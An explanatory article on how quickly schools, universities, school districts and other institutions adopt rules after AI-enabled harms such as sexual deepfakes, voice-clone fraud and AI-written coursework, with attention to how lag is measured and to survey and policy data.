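# How quickly institutions update rules after a new AI-enabled harm appears

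## What counts as institutional lag and how it is measured

Institutional lag is the time between the arrival of a new problem and the moment when an institution has a rule against it. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn described the general pattern, in which machines change first and customs and laws follow, and called it cultural lag. Over the past few years AI has created a series of new cases, because cheap tools let anyone make forgeries that once took skill. The measured lag for schools, employers and platforms depends on which start and end dates are used, and on how institutions that have not acted are counted.

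### Three harms and three kinds of institution

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Laws and policies usually classify it as nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes real photographs. The easiest way to make one is with a "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary photo into a fake nude. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them.

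A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Fraudsters use it to pose as somebody the victim trusts, such as a chief executive who needs an urgent transfer or a relative in trouble. Bengio and colleagues report cases of executives authorising transfers of millions and ordinary people sending smaller sums to a supposed loved one. In one study they cite, listeners took the clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. The usual defence is a callback check, in which staff who receive a request for money ring the supposed sender on a number already on file.

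AI plagiarism is presenting AI-generated work as one's own where that is not allowed. This harm is unusual because its definition depends on the rules. A fake nude does damage whatever a school's rules are, but until a school decides what help pupils may use, it is often unclear whether handing in a chatbot's essay breaks any rule.

Institutions differ in how they make rules. Schools, from single primary schools to districts and universities, usually make them through boards and committees that meet on a schedule. An employer can issue a binding memo the same day. Platforms (social networks, app stores, search engines and the services that sell the AI tools themselves) rewrite their own terms and can enforce them with software. These differences suggest that schools are the slowest to update their rules, but this has to be checked against the dates of actual changes.

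### Four dates and the lags between them

Institutional lag is measured from the emergence date, which is the day the harm first became practical for ordinary people, or else its first documented case. It can be measured to any of three later points. The first response is the institution's first official act against the harm, such as a block, a memo or a warning. This can come quickly. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), a statistical study of incident reports. The second point is a formal rule, meaning a written, binding policy that names the harm or clearly covers it. The third, later still, is the rule in practice, when the people bound by the rule know it and somebody enforces it.

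In an invented example, nudify apps become easy to use on 1 January 2023, and the press reports the first case at a school on 1 October. On 1 December the head of Hillcrest, a secondary school, writes to warn parents. The governors add AI-generated images to the conduct code on 1 September 2024. Nobody explains the change to pupils or trains the staff who must apply it until 1 February 2025.

| Hillcrest's step | Lag from the first usable apps | Lag from the first reported case |
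|---|---|---|
| First response (letter to parents) | 11 months | 2 months |
| Formal rule (conduct code) | 20 months | 11 months |
| Rule in practice (pupils and staff informed) | 25 months | 16 months |

The lag for the same school and the same harm ranges from two months to more than two years, depending on how it is measured. A head protecting the school's reputation would choose the top right cell of the table, while a pupil whose picture was shared in autumn 2024 would care about the bottom row.

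The measured lag depends on which start and end dates are chosen, as the European Union's AI Act shows. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, puts the Act's "legislation lag" at about 610 days, from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024. But the Act did not apply generally until 24 months later, which makes the lag 1,341 days. Under the amended text that Liu (2026) summarises in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, core requirements for high-risk systems wait until December 2027 or August 2028, at least five years after ChatGPT's launch. The start date is also debatable. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so one could argue that the first response came nineteen months before the launch from which Kim measures.

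*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses another interval, from the proposal of a federal AI provision to its enactment, and contrasts it with the gap of under 100 days between OpenAI's models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The first interval is a fair measure of how slowly a legislature acts on a proposed provision, but it leaves out all the time before the proposal.

### Institutions that have not acted yet

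Suppose ten schools face the same new harm in the same month. Three adopt a formal rule, after two, four and six months, and the other seven still have none when the observer stops counting at month six. The average of the known lags is four months, but it describes only the three schools that adopted a rule. The lags of the other seven are right-censored, meaning they are known only to exceed six months. The median for all ten schools also exceeds six months, because the fifth and sixth shortest lags both belong to schools without a rule.

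Leaving out the seven institutions that have not yet acted always makes the group look faster than it is. The error is largest early on, when only the quickest have had time to act. This matters especially for AI harms, because most are only a few years old.

The hazard is the chance that an institution without a rule adopts one in the next period. Using it keeps the seven schools that still had no rule at month six in the count. One of the ten schools acted in the first two months, a hazard of 10%. One of the remaining nine acted in the next two months (11%), and one of the remaining eight in the two months after that (12.5%). The adoption curve tracks the share of all the schools that have a rule, here 10%, 20% and 30%. You can calculate either measure from the other. For example, multiplying the chances of not acting in each period, 0.9 × 0.889 × 0.875, gives 0.7, the share still without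 a rule at month six.

One can also estimate a single monthly hazard by pooling the whole period. The three schools that adopted a rule spent 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 months without one, and the other seven spent 42, so three adoptions in 54 school-months give a hazard of about 5.6% a month. If that rate held, half the schools would have a rule after roughly twelve months, three times the naive average. But three adoptions are weak evidence for any rate, and some schools may never adopt a rule.

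A few very long waits can also distort an average. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of software-security advisories on GitHub, is relevant here only for its method. In its historical comparison group, 57.5% of advisories received a review within one day, but the mean wait was 35.23 days because some waits were very long, up to 2,319.1 days. Capping every wait at 91.9 days lowered the mean to 8.25 days. The paper therefore also reports the survival function, the share of advisories still waiting after a given number of days, which is one minus the adoption curve.

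Adoption often follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Kim assumes this shape for institutions, following Everett Rogers's work on how innovations spread, and writes it as dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y), where y is the share of rules already in place. Dividing by the share without a rule, 1 − y, gives a hazard of k·y, so each remaining institution becomes more likely to adopt a rule as more of the others do. Kim's calibration, two years to get from 10% to 90%, gives a hazard of just under 2% a month when a tenth have acted and about 9% a month at the halfway mark. Imitation would produce such a pattern, but Kim does not test for it, and ten schools whose hazard rises only from 10% to 12.5% could not settle the question either.

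### Disputed dates, old rules and unread rules

Emergence dates are the weakest part of most lag figures because no one announces the first case of a harm, such as the first nudified photo in a school. *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers*, from the online publication Indicator, includes a map made with *Wired* that links to 88 known school cases in 28 countries. Indicator calls this the tip of the iceberg and cites an estimate by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, of as many as 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries. The two figures measure different things, but the estimate is well over a thousand times larger. The first documented case therefore probably came well after the first actual one, and a lag counted from it is too short. Fraud is also underreported. Bengio and colleagues note that embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people and institutions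 from reporting it, and that most of the evidence comes from incident databases.

An old general rule may already cover the new harm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of FINRA, the body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its Regulatory Notice 24-09 on AI created no new duties and referred firms back to the technology-neutral rules that already bound them. A study would find a lag only if it dated the rule by the notice rather than by the older rules.

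Some cases are hard to classify because it is unclear whether an existing rule "plainly" covers the new harm. A rule requiring a callback check for every change of bank details plainly does, because the check works against a cloned voice even if the rule's author had never heard of AI. A ban on sharing nude photographs of other pupils covers deepfakes less clearly, since the body in the picture is not the pupil's. Under a plagiarism code that forbids handing in "another person's work", a student can argue that a chatbot is not a person. Coverage is also uneven in schools' photo-consent forms. *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) reports on a survey of school heads in which two in five had seen pupil images misused, manipulated or used for blackmail, while fewer than half said that their consent process addressed AI deepfakes.

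Some rules exist but are not well known to the people they cover. *Schools' AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students* (Langreo, 2025) reports that 60% of 990 surveyed teachers, principals and district administrators disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them. More than a year later, Education Week (2026) reported that 48% of teachers had only informal guidance and 34% had none. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) cites survey data showing that many educators are not well versed in the risk of deepfakes.

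Surveys are difficult to use as a source of adoption curves because respondents may not know their institution's rules. In a survey published by Fortune (2026), 29% of national respondents said that their district had a formal AI policy. The other 71% included both people whose district had no policy and people who had never heard of theirs. A poll of staff therefore measures something between the formal rule and the rule in practice, and it will usually give a longer lag than a count of policy documents, which measures only formal rules. The same caution applies to the measured lags of universities.

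### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Most writing about slow institutions doesn't use dates of this kind. Legal scholars speak of the pacing problem, the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) presents the argument at book length. Its introduction, by Andrew Askland, uses privacy regulation as an example. Drafters write rules for a technology as it exists at one moment, and the technology has changed by the time the rules take effect. Most respondents to *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a structured survey of specialists on European AI policy, thought that AI would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade.

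David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that while a technology is young and people could still steer it, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The pacing problem is about speed, but Collingridge's dilemma would remain even for a legislature that could act overnight, because it would not know what to enact. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

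Collingridge's dilemma fits schools and employers less well than people who cite it often assume. He had in mind control over the technology itself, which a school never had. A school can add a clause to its conduct code about as easily in the third year as in the first, though habits will have formed in the meantime. An app store that hosts nudify apps is closer to his case, because it can remove them and may by then be earning money from them. Collingridge also thought the early lack of knowledge was less complete than the slogan suggests. As Genus and Stirling read him, similar past decisions may provide the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody yet understands the new technology.

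Some critics deny that lag is a fault. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* compares regulation to an investment, in which a regulator that holds back keeps the valuable option to act later with better information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) finds an air of determinism in both the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma, as if technology advanced regardless of what anyone did. These are reasons not to treat every long lag as a failure, but they carry less weight for sexual deepfakes, where the harm is plain from the first case and a school learns little by waiting.

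Liu (2026) tries to make governance lag measurable, defining it as "the delay and capability mismatch" between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to deal with its consequences. The paper is about robots and governments, but the definition applies more widely. Liu divides the lag into observational lag, the time until the effects become reliably visible; institutional lag, the time from a verified signal to a substantive response; and distributive lag, the time until support reaches the people affected. A response is substantive if, for instance, it changes an enforceable obligation or opens a formal review. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu has not yet measured any lag this way, and the numerical triggers in the paper are illustrations.

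The definition gives one answer for Hillcrest, where the table gave six. If the press report of October 2023 counts as a verified signal, the institutional lag is the eleven months from that report to the new conduct code, and the head's letter does not count. The nine months before the report become observational lag, which is fairer to a school that could not have known. Liu would also ask about coverage. A school that deals with every reported image within a week may still lag badly if pupils report only a few of the images.

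## Universities and AI-written coursework

Universities are the best-measured case of institutional lag because the harm reached nearly all of them on the same day. OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022, and students could then get a passable essay in a minute or two. Essay mills had long sold essays, but students had to pay and wait. Lags counted from ChatGPT's release date can be compared directly between universities in Melbourne and Toronto, for example, but less well with those in China, Iran and Russia, where national bans on ChatGPT were in force.

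### The first five months

Xiao, Chen and Bao (2023), in *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing*, searched the websites of the top 500 universities in the 2022 QS World University Rankings for policies on ChatGPT. When they stopped on 2 May 2023, 153 days after ChatGPT's release, they had found policies at 132 universities and could date 126 of the policies.

Aarhus University in Denmark issued the first of the 126 policies on 3 January 2023, 34 days after ChatGPT's release. Some American school districts had already blocked the site by then. Aarhus banned ChatGPT in exams, even where an instructor would have allowed it. Harvard followed 17 days later, banning it in assessed work by default but letting colleges and instructors make exceptions. A day after that, New York University left the decision to its teachers. The last policy appeared on day 153. The mean lag was 107 days and the median 113.

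Both averages leave out the 368 universities that still had no policy anyone could find. Fewer than half of the 500 had acted, so the median time for the whole group is more than 153 days. A quarter had acted within about five months.

Xiao and colleagues also published the number of policies that appeared each month. The hazard for each month is the number of universities that adopted a policy that month divided by the number that still had no dated policy when the month began.

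| Month | New policies | Universities without one at the start | Hazard | Share with a policy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 0 | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| January 2023 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| February 2023 | 28 | 491 | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| March 2023 | 44 | 463 | 9.5% | 16.2% |
| April 2023 | 41 | 419 | 9.8% | 24.4% |

Four more policies came in the first two days of May. The six undated policies stay in the third column throughout, which lowers the rates by less than 0.2 of a percentage point. If April's rate had held, half of the 500 would have had a policy by about the end of August 2023, assuming committees worked through the summer.

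These figures do not fit Kim's S-curve, in which the hazard rises in proportion to the share that has already acted. That share more than doubled between the start of March and the start of April, from 7.4% to 16.2%, so the hazard should have doubled too, but it barely changed. It was also several times higher than Kim's calibration would give that early. Five monthly counts are weak evidence for rejecting the curve, but something other than imitation was probably prompting universities to act in the spring of 2023.

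Averages that count only universities with a policy can also rank groups in the wrong order. Xiao and colleagues name the Netherlands as the fastest country, with a mean of 87.8 days, compared with 111.8 in Australia. But only 5 of 13 Dutch universities had a policy by 2 May, compared with 18 of 26 in Australia. Xiao and colleagues also describe universities in the middle of the ranking as faster than those at the top, because adopters ranked 201 to 300 took 97.5 days on average and those in the top hundred took 107.1. But 50 of the top hundred had a policy, compared with only 18 of the middle group. Australia and the top hundred come out ahead when universities without a policy are included.

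### What the statistical model can show

To find out which universities acted sooner, Xiao and colleagues treated each university on each day as a separate observation until it issued a policy. That made 69,967 university-days, of which about 0.2% were days of adoption. They then fitted a logit model, which relates the odds of an event to a weighted sum of characteristics:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁·reputation + b₂·English-speaking + b₃·log(peers) + b₄·search interest + …

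The daily hazard, p, is the chance that a university still without a policy issues one that day. A university that never issued a policy contributes all 153 of its days to the estimate. Each additional unit of a characteristic multiplies the daily odds of issuing a policy by e^b, where b is that characteristic's coefficient.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Effect on the daily odds | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
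| Academic reputation (QS score out of 100) | 0.018 | 20% higher for ten more points | 0.032 |
| English-speaking country | 1.057 | 2.9 times as high | 0.044 |
| Google searches for "ChatGPT" (index up to 100) | 0.045 | 57% higher for ten more points | under 0.001 |
| Peers in the same country with a policy (logarithm) | −0.129 | no significant effect | 0.390 |
| Position in the QS ranking | −0.001 | no significant effect | 0.491 |

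The search-interest result has the smallest p-value and is the hardest to interpret. The number of peers with a policy can only rise over time, and search interest correlates with it at 0.42, so search interest is partly a measure of the date. As the spring went on, committees also held their scheduled meetings, exams came closer, and teachers had more time to see what ChatGPT could do. Xiao and colleagues report no control for the date, so any of these could explain the coefficient.

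The language result has a different problem. The model includes country fixed effects, meaning a separate baseline for every country. These baselines already account for anything that all of a country's universities share, including language, so the model cannot estimate a separate effect for language. The figure of 2.9 probably depends on which baselines the software dropped. The raw counts are better evidence. In the five English-speaking countries, 96 of 187 universities (51%) had a policy, compared with 36 of 313 (12%) elsewhere. This gap may be partly an artefact, since a policy on a staff intranet or on a page in Korean is easier to miss. Xiao and colleagues concede that some policies may not have been public.

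Academic reputation and rank correlate at −0.84, as expected, because the ranking is built partly from the reputation score. A model that contains both has to divide one association between them, so the null result for rank does not mean that rank is irrelevant. The number of universities with a policy fell from 50 in the first hundred of the ranking to 34, 18, 17 and 13 in the next four hundreds. A famous university is also likely to have a teaching centre, a legal office and reporters asking about its response to ChatGPT, and the model cannot show which of these matters.

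The null result for peers fits the flat hazard of March and April, but it is weak evidence that universities ignore each other. The variable counts only peers in the same country, and a university in Singapore may well copy Harvard. LaFrance (2026), in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared the policies of the 50 flagship public universities in the United States and found that most had settled on the same arrangement, in which instructors decide on AI use in coursework and the central administration handles data and approved tools. LaFrance attributes this similarity to common pressures. Copying would also produce it, and could affect what a rule says without affecting when a university adopts it.

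The model is a fair description of which universities acted first. They were well-regarded universities in English-speaking countries, and they acted when many people were searching for ChatGPT. The model gives no reason to think that a university could act faster by improving its reputation score.

### From guidance to binding rules

Xiao and colleagues defined a policy broadly, to include "guidelines and procedures" of any kind, and classed a university as embracing ChatGPT if it had no university-level restrictions. Of the 132 universities, 34 had amended their academic integrity rules to cover AI, 40 had issued guidance for instructors and 19 had guidelines for students. If only the amended integrity rules count as formal rules, about 7% of the 500 universities had one after five months, not 26%. Cambridge, one of the 34, revised its misconduct policy in April 2023 to state that AI-generated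 text is not a student's own work.

Later counts use different samples, so they cannot be combined into one adoption curve. Jin, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, sampled 60 leading universities, ten from each of six world regions, and found that 41 had university-wide policies or guidance by 20 January 2024, nearly 14 months after the release. The regional gap remained even though they searched in the universities' own languages. The 40 universities they analysed included all ten from Oceania and nine from North America, but only four from Asia and three from Latin America. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (2025) covers leading universities in three countries. All 31 American universities had at least one guideline, while in China one university issued a guideline in 2023 and the rest followed in 2024.

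The numbers are much lower outside the leading universities. LaFrance cites surveys by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, in which the share of respondents reporting an AI acceptable-use policy rose from 23% in 2024 to 39% in 2025. These figures understate how many institutions had responded in some way, because they leave out those that had only issued guidance. They are probably closer to the share with formal rules, though staff surveys tend to undercount those too.

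Australia was among the quickest countries to respond in 2023, but more than three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, its universities still relied on guidance instead of binding rules for much of the detail. Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, applied the public documents of 20 Australian universities, as they stood in July 2026, to 15 invented cases. In one, a student has a chatbot rewrite the language of an essay and declares it; in another, a student hands in work built on an AI draft and denies having used AI. In 100 of the 300 combinations of university and case, the binding rules did not mention generative AI at all. Guidance supplied an answer in 88 of these. In 56 of the 300, even rules and guidance together gave no defensible answer.

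Poudyal chose borderline cases, which makes the rules look patchier than they would for ordinary cheating. An independent second coder agreed with the original classification in only 57% of a sample of 75. The exact counts are therefore less certain, but the disagreement also suggests that a student reading the same pages could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

### Does prestige still matter?

Chan (2026), *How Colleges and Universities are Adopting AI in Higher Education*, appears to contradict the finding on reputation. Chan scored the top 100 universities in the Times Higher Education ranking on 20 yes-or-no indicators, using their websites between January and May 2026. The scores had almost no correlation with rank (r ≈ 0.04). With 100 universities, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.16 and 0.24, so there could be a weak link but not a strong one.

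The narrow sample explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of adopters fell from 50 among the top hundred universities to 13 among the fifth hundred, and a sample that stops at number 100 misses most of that decline. But half of the top hundred had acted by May 2023 and half had not, so a pattern could still have appeared within that group.

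A bigger reason is that Chan did not measure how quickly universities made rules. Most of the indicators cover matters such as AI degrees, research centres, senior AI posts, student societies and campus chatbots. A few record whether a policy for students or staff exists, but none records when it appeared, so a university that wrote its rule in January 2023 would score the same as one that waited until 2024. By 2026 all 100 universities had an AI task force. Chan also warns that the index did not control for money, size or national regulation, and that nobody has validated it.

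Some differences reappear in a wider sample. *How Are U.S. Universities Responding to AI?* (Teleki, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used paid annotators to score 79 American institutions, from Stanford to small liberal arts colleges, on their public AI rules, support and oversight in December 2025. Large universities and public research universities tended to score higher than small and teaching-focused ones. AI research output made almost no difference to the score. The University of New Hampshire came first and the California Institute of Technology 71st. The annotators often disagreed with one another, and again the scores don't show when each university adopted its rules. Still, the results suggest that administrative capacity, meaning central offices whose job is to write and publish rules, is a likelier explanation for the differences than fame.

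### One university's rule in the classroom

A university's AI policy is of little use to students if their teachers do not apply it. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) examines how teachers applied a rule at St. John Fisher University, a small private university in Rochester, New York. From autumn 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release, the university required every syllabus to carry a statement on AI, and each teacher had to choose one of three versions, which prohibited, permitted or required its use. Coders read more than 3,300 syllabi from five semesters.

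In the first semester, no AI statement was found for 107 of 657 course sections, about one in six. Two years later, none was found for 23 of 1,020 sections. These counts are unusually direct evidence of how the rule worked in practice, and they suggest that a university-wide mandate took more than one semester to reach every course.

The share of courses with a blanket ban on AI fell from 57% in autumn 2023 to 23% in autumn 2025. Of that 34-point fall, 20 points came in autumn 2024, when the form teachers used to state their AI policy changed. Until that summer, a teacher who wanted to ban AI in an essay but allow it in a project had to pick one label for the whole course. The new form let teachers tick several categories and explain them assignment by assignment. The share of courses with a blanket ban dropped from 52% to 32% that semester, then rose to 34% before falling to 23%.

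Over the same two years, the share of courses that prohibited AI for at least some work hardly changed, from 57% in the first semester to 59% in the last. The share that required AI rose from 3% to 8%. Teachers at St. John Fisher became more willing to allow AI for some work, but most still wanted other work done without it, so they had to find a way to check that students had complied.

### Adopting and dropping AI detectors

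Many universities first tried to check coursework with AI-text detectors, which estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage. One of the best known comes from Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker universities already used. Detectors sometimes miss AI text and sometimes flag honest work. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, cites tests that found them inaccurate, unreliable, and especially prone to misclassifying the writing of non-native English speakers.

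Several universities have since reversed course. The South African dates below come from Mashabane's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026). The dates for Vanderbilt and Washington State come from Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), a web page that quotes the universities' statements.

| University | What it dropped | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt (US) | Turnitin's AI detector | August 2023 | False positives |
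| Cape Town | AI detector | October 2025 | Reliability |
| Stellenbosch | Turnitin's AI detector | End of 2025 | Reliability |
| Washington State (US) | AI-detection contract | February 2026 | False positives, weak evidence |
| Arcadia (US) | Turnitin's AI detector | June 2026 | New contract terms |
| Free State (South Africa) | AI-detection software | 1 July 2026 | Reliability |

Cape Town stopped using AI detectors 26 months after Vanderbilt did, and Free State nearly three years after. Withdrawing a bad measure can also be slow, and these delays were far longer than the quicker universities took to introduce a first policy. The University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg told Mashabane that it had never used detectors because people knew from the start that they produced both false positives and false negatives.

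The case for keeping AI detectors rests on a low error rate. North-West University in South Africa, which uses detector reports only as a reason to investigate further, says its tool's false-positive rate is below 1%. According to Washington State's memo, its detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, so even a 1% rate would have flagged almost 1,500 honest pieces of work. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a "not responsible" finding because the detector was the only evidence. A flag can be a sensible reason to talk to a student, but it is poor proof of misconduct.

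Some withdrawals are about contracts rather than accuracy. Arcadia University's help-desk notice, *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026), gives updated terms as the reason. Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in leaving Turnitin entirely, including its plagiarism checker. The University of Southampton's *Turnitin* page for staff explains that the company intended to change its licence so that it could train AI services on student work. Turnitin has postponed the change, and told Luckhurst that it trains a classifier to recognise AI text, not a generative model. Westminster's stated reason was that the checker is "largely ineffective" against students' use of generative AI. In late November, Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reported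 that University College London was also reconsidering its use of Turnitin.

Written policies that address detection have moved the same way. Ansari coded 55 university, sector and publisher documents, and 32 took no position on detection. Of the other 23, 16 rejected detectors and one required them. Teleki and colleagues found that American universities often mention detectors in their integrity materials but rarely specify how staff may use the results.

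### How far assessment has changed

If software cannot establish who wrote an essay, universities have to supervise students to find out what they can do unaided. The universities of Cape Town, Stellenbosch and the Free State told Mashabane that they were turning to supervised assessments, oral presentations and work that lecturers can follow over time. Ansari describes a growing preference for "two-lane" designs, in which some supervised tasks test unaided ability and the rest allow AI, often on a graded scale of permitted uses. Of the 55 documents, 31 define named categories of AI use, 21 call for an oral check or a record of the working process, and only four prohibit AI by default. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study from Madrid's technical university, examined a separate collection of 91 university policies and found that 14 prohibit AI entirely.

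Redesigning assessment is still more often recommended than adopted as the main response. Ansari classed seven documents as chiefly about redesign and 17 as chiefly about asking students to declare their AI use. Most of the rest combined approaches or integrated AI. Declarations are easy to introduce, but the limited evidence Ansari found suggests that many students do not complete them. Supervised and oral exams need rooms and examiners, and the Madrid study found that university policies were least developed in operational matters, including budgets and infrastructure. This may be why a university that could publish guidance in 34 days can take years to change how it examines students.

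The counts need some caution because Ansari alone finalised the codes, nearly half the documents are British, and nine come from King's College London. They also record what universities have declared, not what examiners do. St. John Fisher's syllabi show how AI rules spread from course to course, but measuring how long assessment itself took to change would require a comparable count of courses that replaced take-home essays with supervised work.

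## School districts and AI-written homework

School districts own many of the laptops their pupils use and run the networks in their buildings, so they could block ChatGPT with a filter before any committee had agreed on a policy. Universities rarely tried this. The quickest districts blocked it within about a month of its release, before Aarhus published the first university policy. Districts still had to decide what help to allow pupils with an essay. Most American districts took years to do so, and by early 2026 many still had not.

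### Two quick blocks and a slow rule

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). New York, worried about cheating, added ChatGPT to a list of restricted sites that included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube (Klein, 2023, *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*).

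New York City reversed its position on 18 May 2023. David Banks, the city's schools chancellor, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers, and he encouraged schools to explore it. Education Week asked whether the city had lifted its block but had no answer by the time it published. In Los Angeles, the superintendent said that August that he was considering a more permissive policy. By March 2024 the district was launching its own AI platform, Ed, which later failed, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026).

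| Date | Days after ChatGPT's release | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 31 at most | | Blocks ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | 32 to 62 | Blocks ChatGPT | |
| 18 May 2023 | 169 | Chancellor encourages its use | |
| August 2023 | 244 to 274 | | Superintendent considers a looser policy |
| 24 March 2026 | 1,210 | Publishes draft guidance | |
| 2 September 2026 | 1,372 | Bans student use up to eighth grade for one year | Blocks generative AI for all students for one year |

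New York's first systemwide guidance came more than three years after its block. New York City Public Schools (2026) said the work had taken a year, so it began well over two years after the block. Other districts had also set aside rules for students. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports that district leaders said they were concentrating on getting teachers to use AI, mainly because it could make teachers' jobs easier.

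The draft sorted uses of AI by risk into traffic-light categories. It prohibited AI for grading and counselling, among other things, but put nearly all student use in the yellow category, where individual teachers decide. Accounts differ on whether it covered homework. The city's announcement listed academic integrity among the draft's policies. Remapping Debate's *NYC DOE* (2026), a hostile review published two days later, quoted the city's own plan, in which "homework and academic integrity" was still "under development" and due in a fuller playbook about three months later. Both accounts could be right if the draft set out principles and left the details for later, but the city would then still have had no detailed rule on the problem that had led it to block ChatGPT.

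Parents and teachers objected that the draft did too little to restrict AI. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) reported that more than half the City Council backed a moratorium. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded in May that "we missed the mark". After nearly 6,500 comments, according to Chalkbeat, the city postponed the final version it had promised for June, and in July Samuels asked schools to stop buying software until that version was ready.

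New York City's final policy of 2 September was far stricter. Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reported a one-year pause covering about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils. High schools may use AI in limited ways, for subjects such as AI literacy, and there are exceptions for pupils with disabilities and English learners. Hours later, Los Angeles announced that it was using software to block all generative AI on student laptops and tablets, which surprised members of its school board, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (2026). The block covers an estimated 378,000 students. A committee that met for the first time that day will recommend longer-term rules by the end of the 2026–27 school year, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

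Both districts responded within about two months, and both then took 45 months to reach a binding restriction, which lasts only a year. So how quickly a district first responds is a poor guide to when it will have a rule or how long the rule will last. The city does not seem to have learned much during the delay. Its draft badly misjudged what parents wanted, and Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that officials admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using.

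The September restrictions are also a weak answer to AI plagiarism. They grew out of parents' general concerns about technology in classrooms, as Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. In Los Angeles they followed a unanimous board vote in April to limit screen time. New York's ban covers pupils only through eighth grade, though older pupils use AI more for homework. Neither district's filter covers a family's own computer. Klein writes that a complete ban is very difficult even on school devices because so many digital tools now include AI. Eight days before term, New York was disabling AI features in 38 programs already in its schools and had not said which ones.

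Other places may follow. News From The States reports that smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have blocked or limited AI tools, and that about half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

### Why the surveys seem to disagree

Surveys put the share of American schools with a rule on AI anywhere from a third to nearly four-fifths. CoSN, an association for school technology leaders, found that 79% of districts had AI guidelines, up from 57% a year earlier (*U.S. State of EdTech 2026*, 2026). In surveys by RAND, a research organisation, in the 2024–25 school year, 45% of principals reported a policy on AI use and 34% of teachers reported one on AI and academic integrity (eSchool News, *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*, 2026). In *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026),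 42% of principals surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 reported a written policy.

CoSN's 79% figure includes every district whose technology leader did not answer "no guidelines". Respondents could name several kinds of policy, and a district that had only added a line on AI to its software purchasing rules qualifies. Far fewer districts had addressed AI in their academic integrity rules, though the share rose from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026.

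| Who answered | When | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| District technology leaders (CoSN) | Early 2026 | Any AI guidelines | 79% |
| District technology leaders (CoSN) | Early 2026 | Academic integrity policy covering AI | 46% |
| Principals (RAND) | 2024–25 | School or district policy on AI use | 45% |
| Principals (Campos and Singleton) | Winter 2025–26 | Written policy on generative AI | 42% |
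| Teachers (RAND) | 2024–25 | Policy on AI and academic integrity | 34% |

The surveys mostly agree when the question and the year match. In 2025, 32% of technology leaders and 34% of teachers reported an academic integrity policy that dealt with AI. The closeness is partly luck, because each technology leader answers for one district regardless of its size, while a national sample of teachers draws more heavily on large districts. Still, it means that the gap between 79% and 34% comes mostly from the difference between "any guideline" and "a rule on cheating", plus a year's growth.

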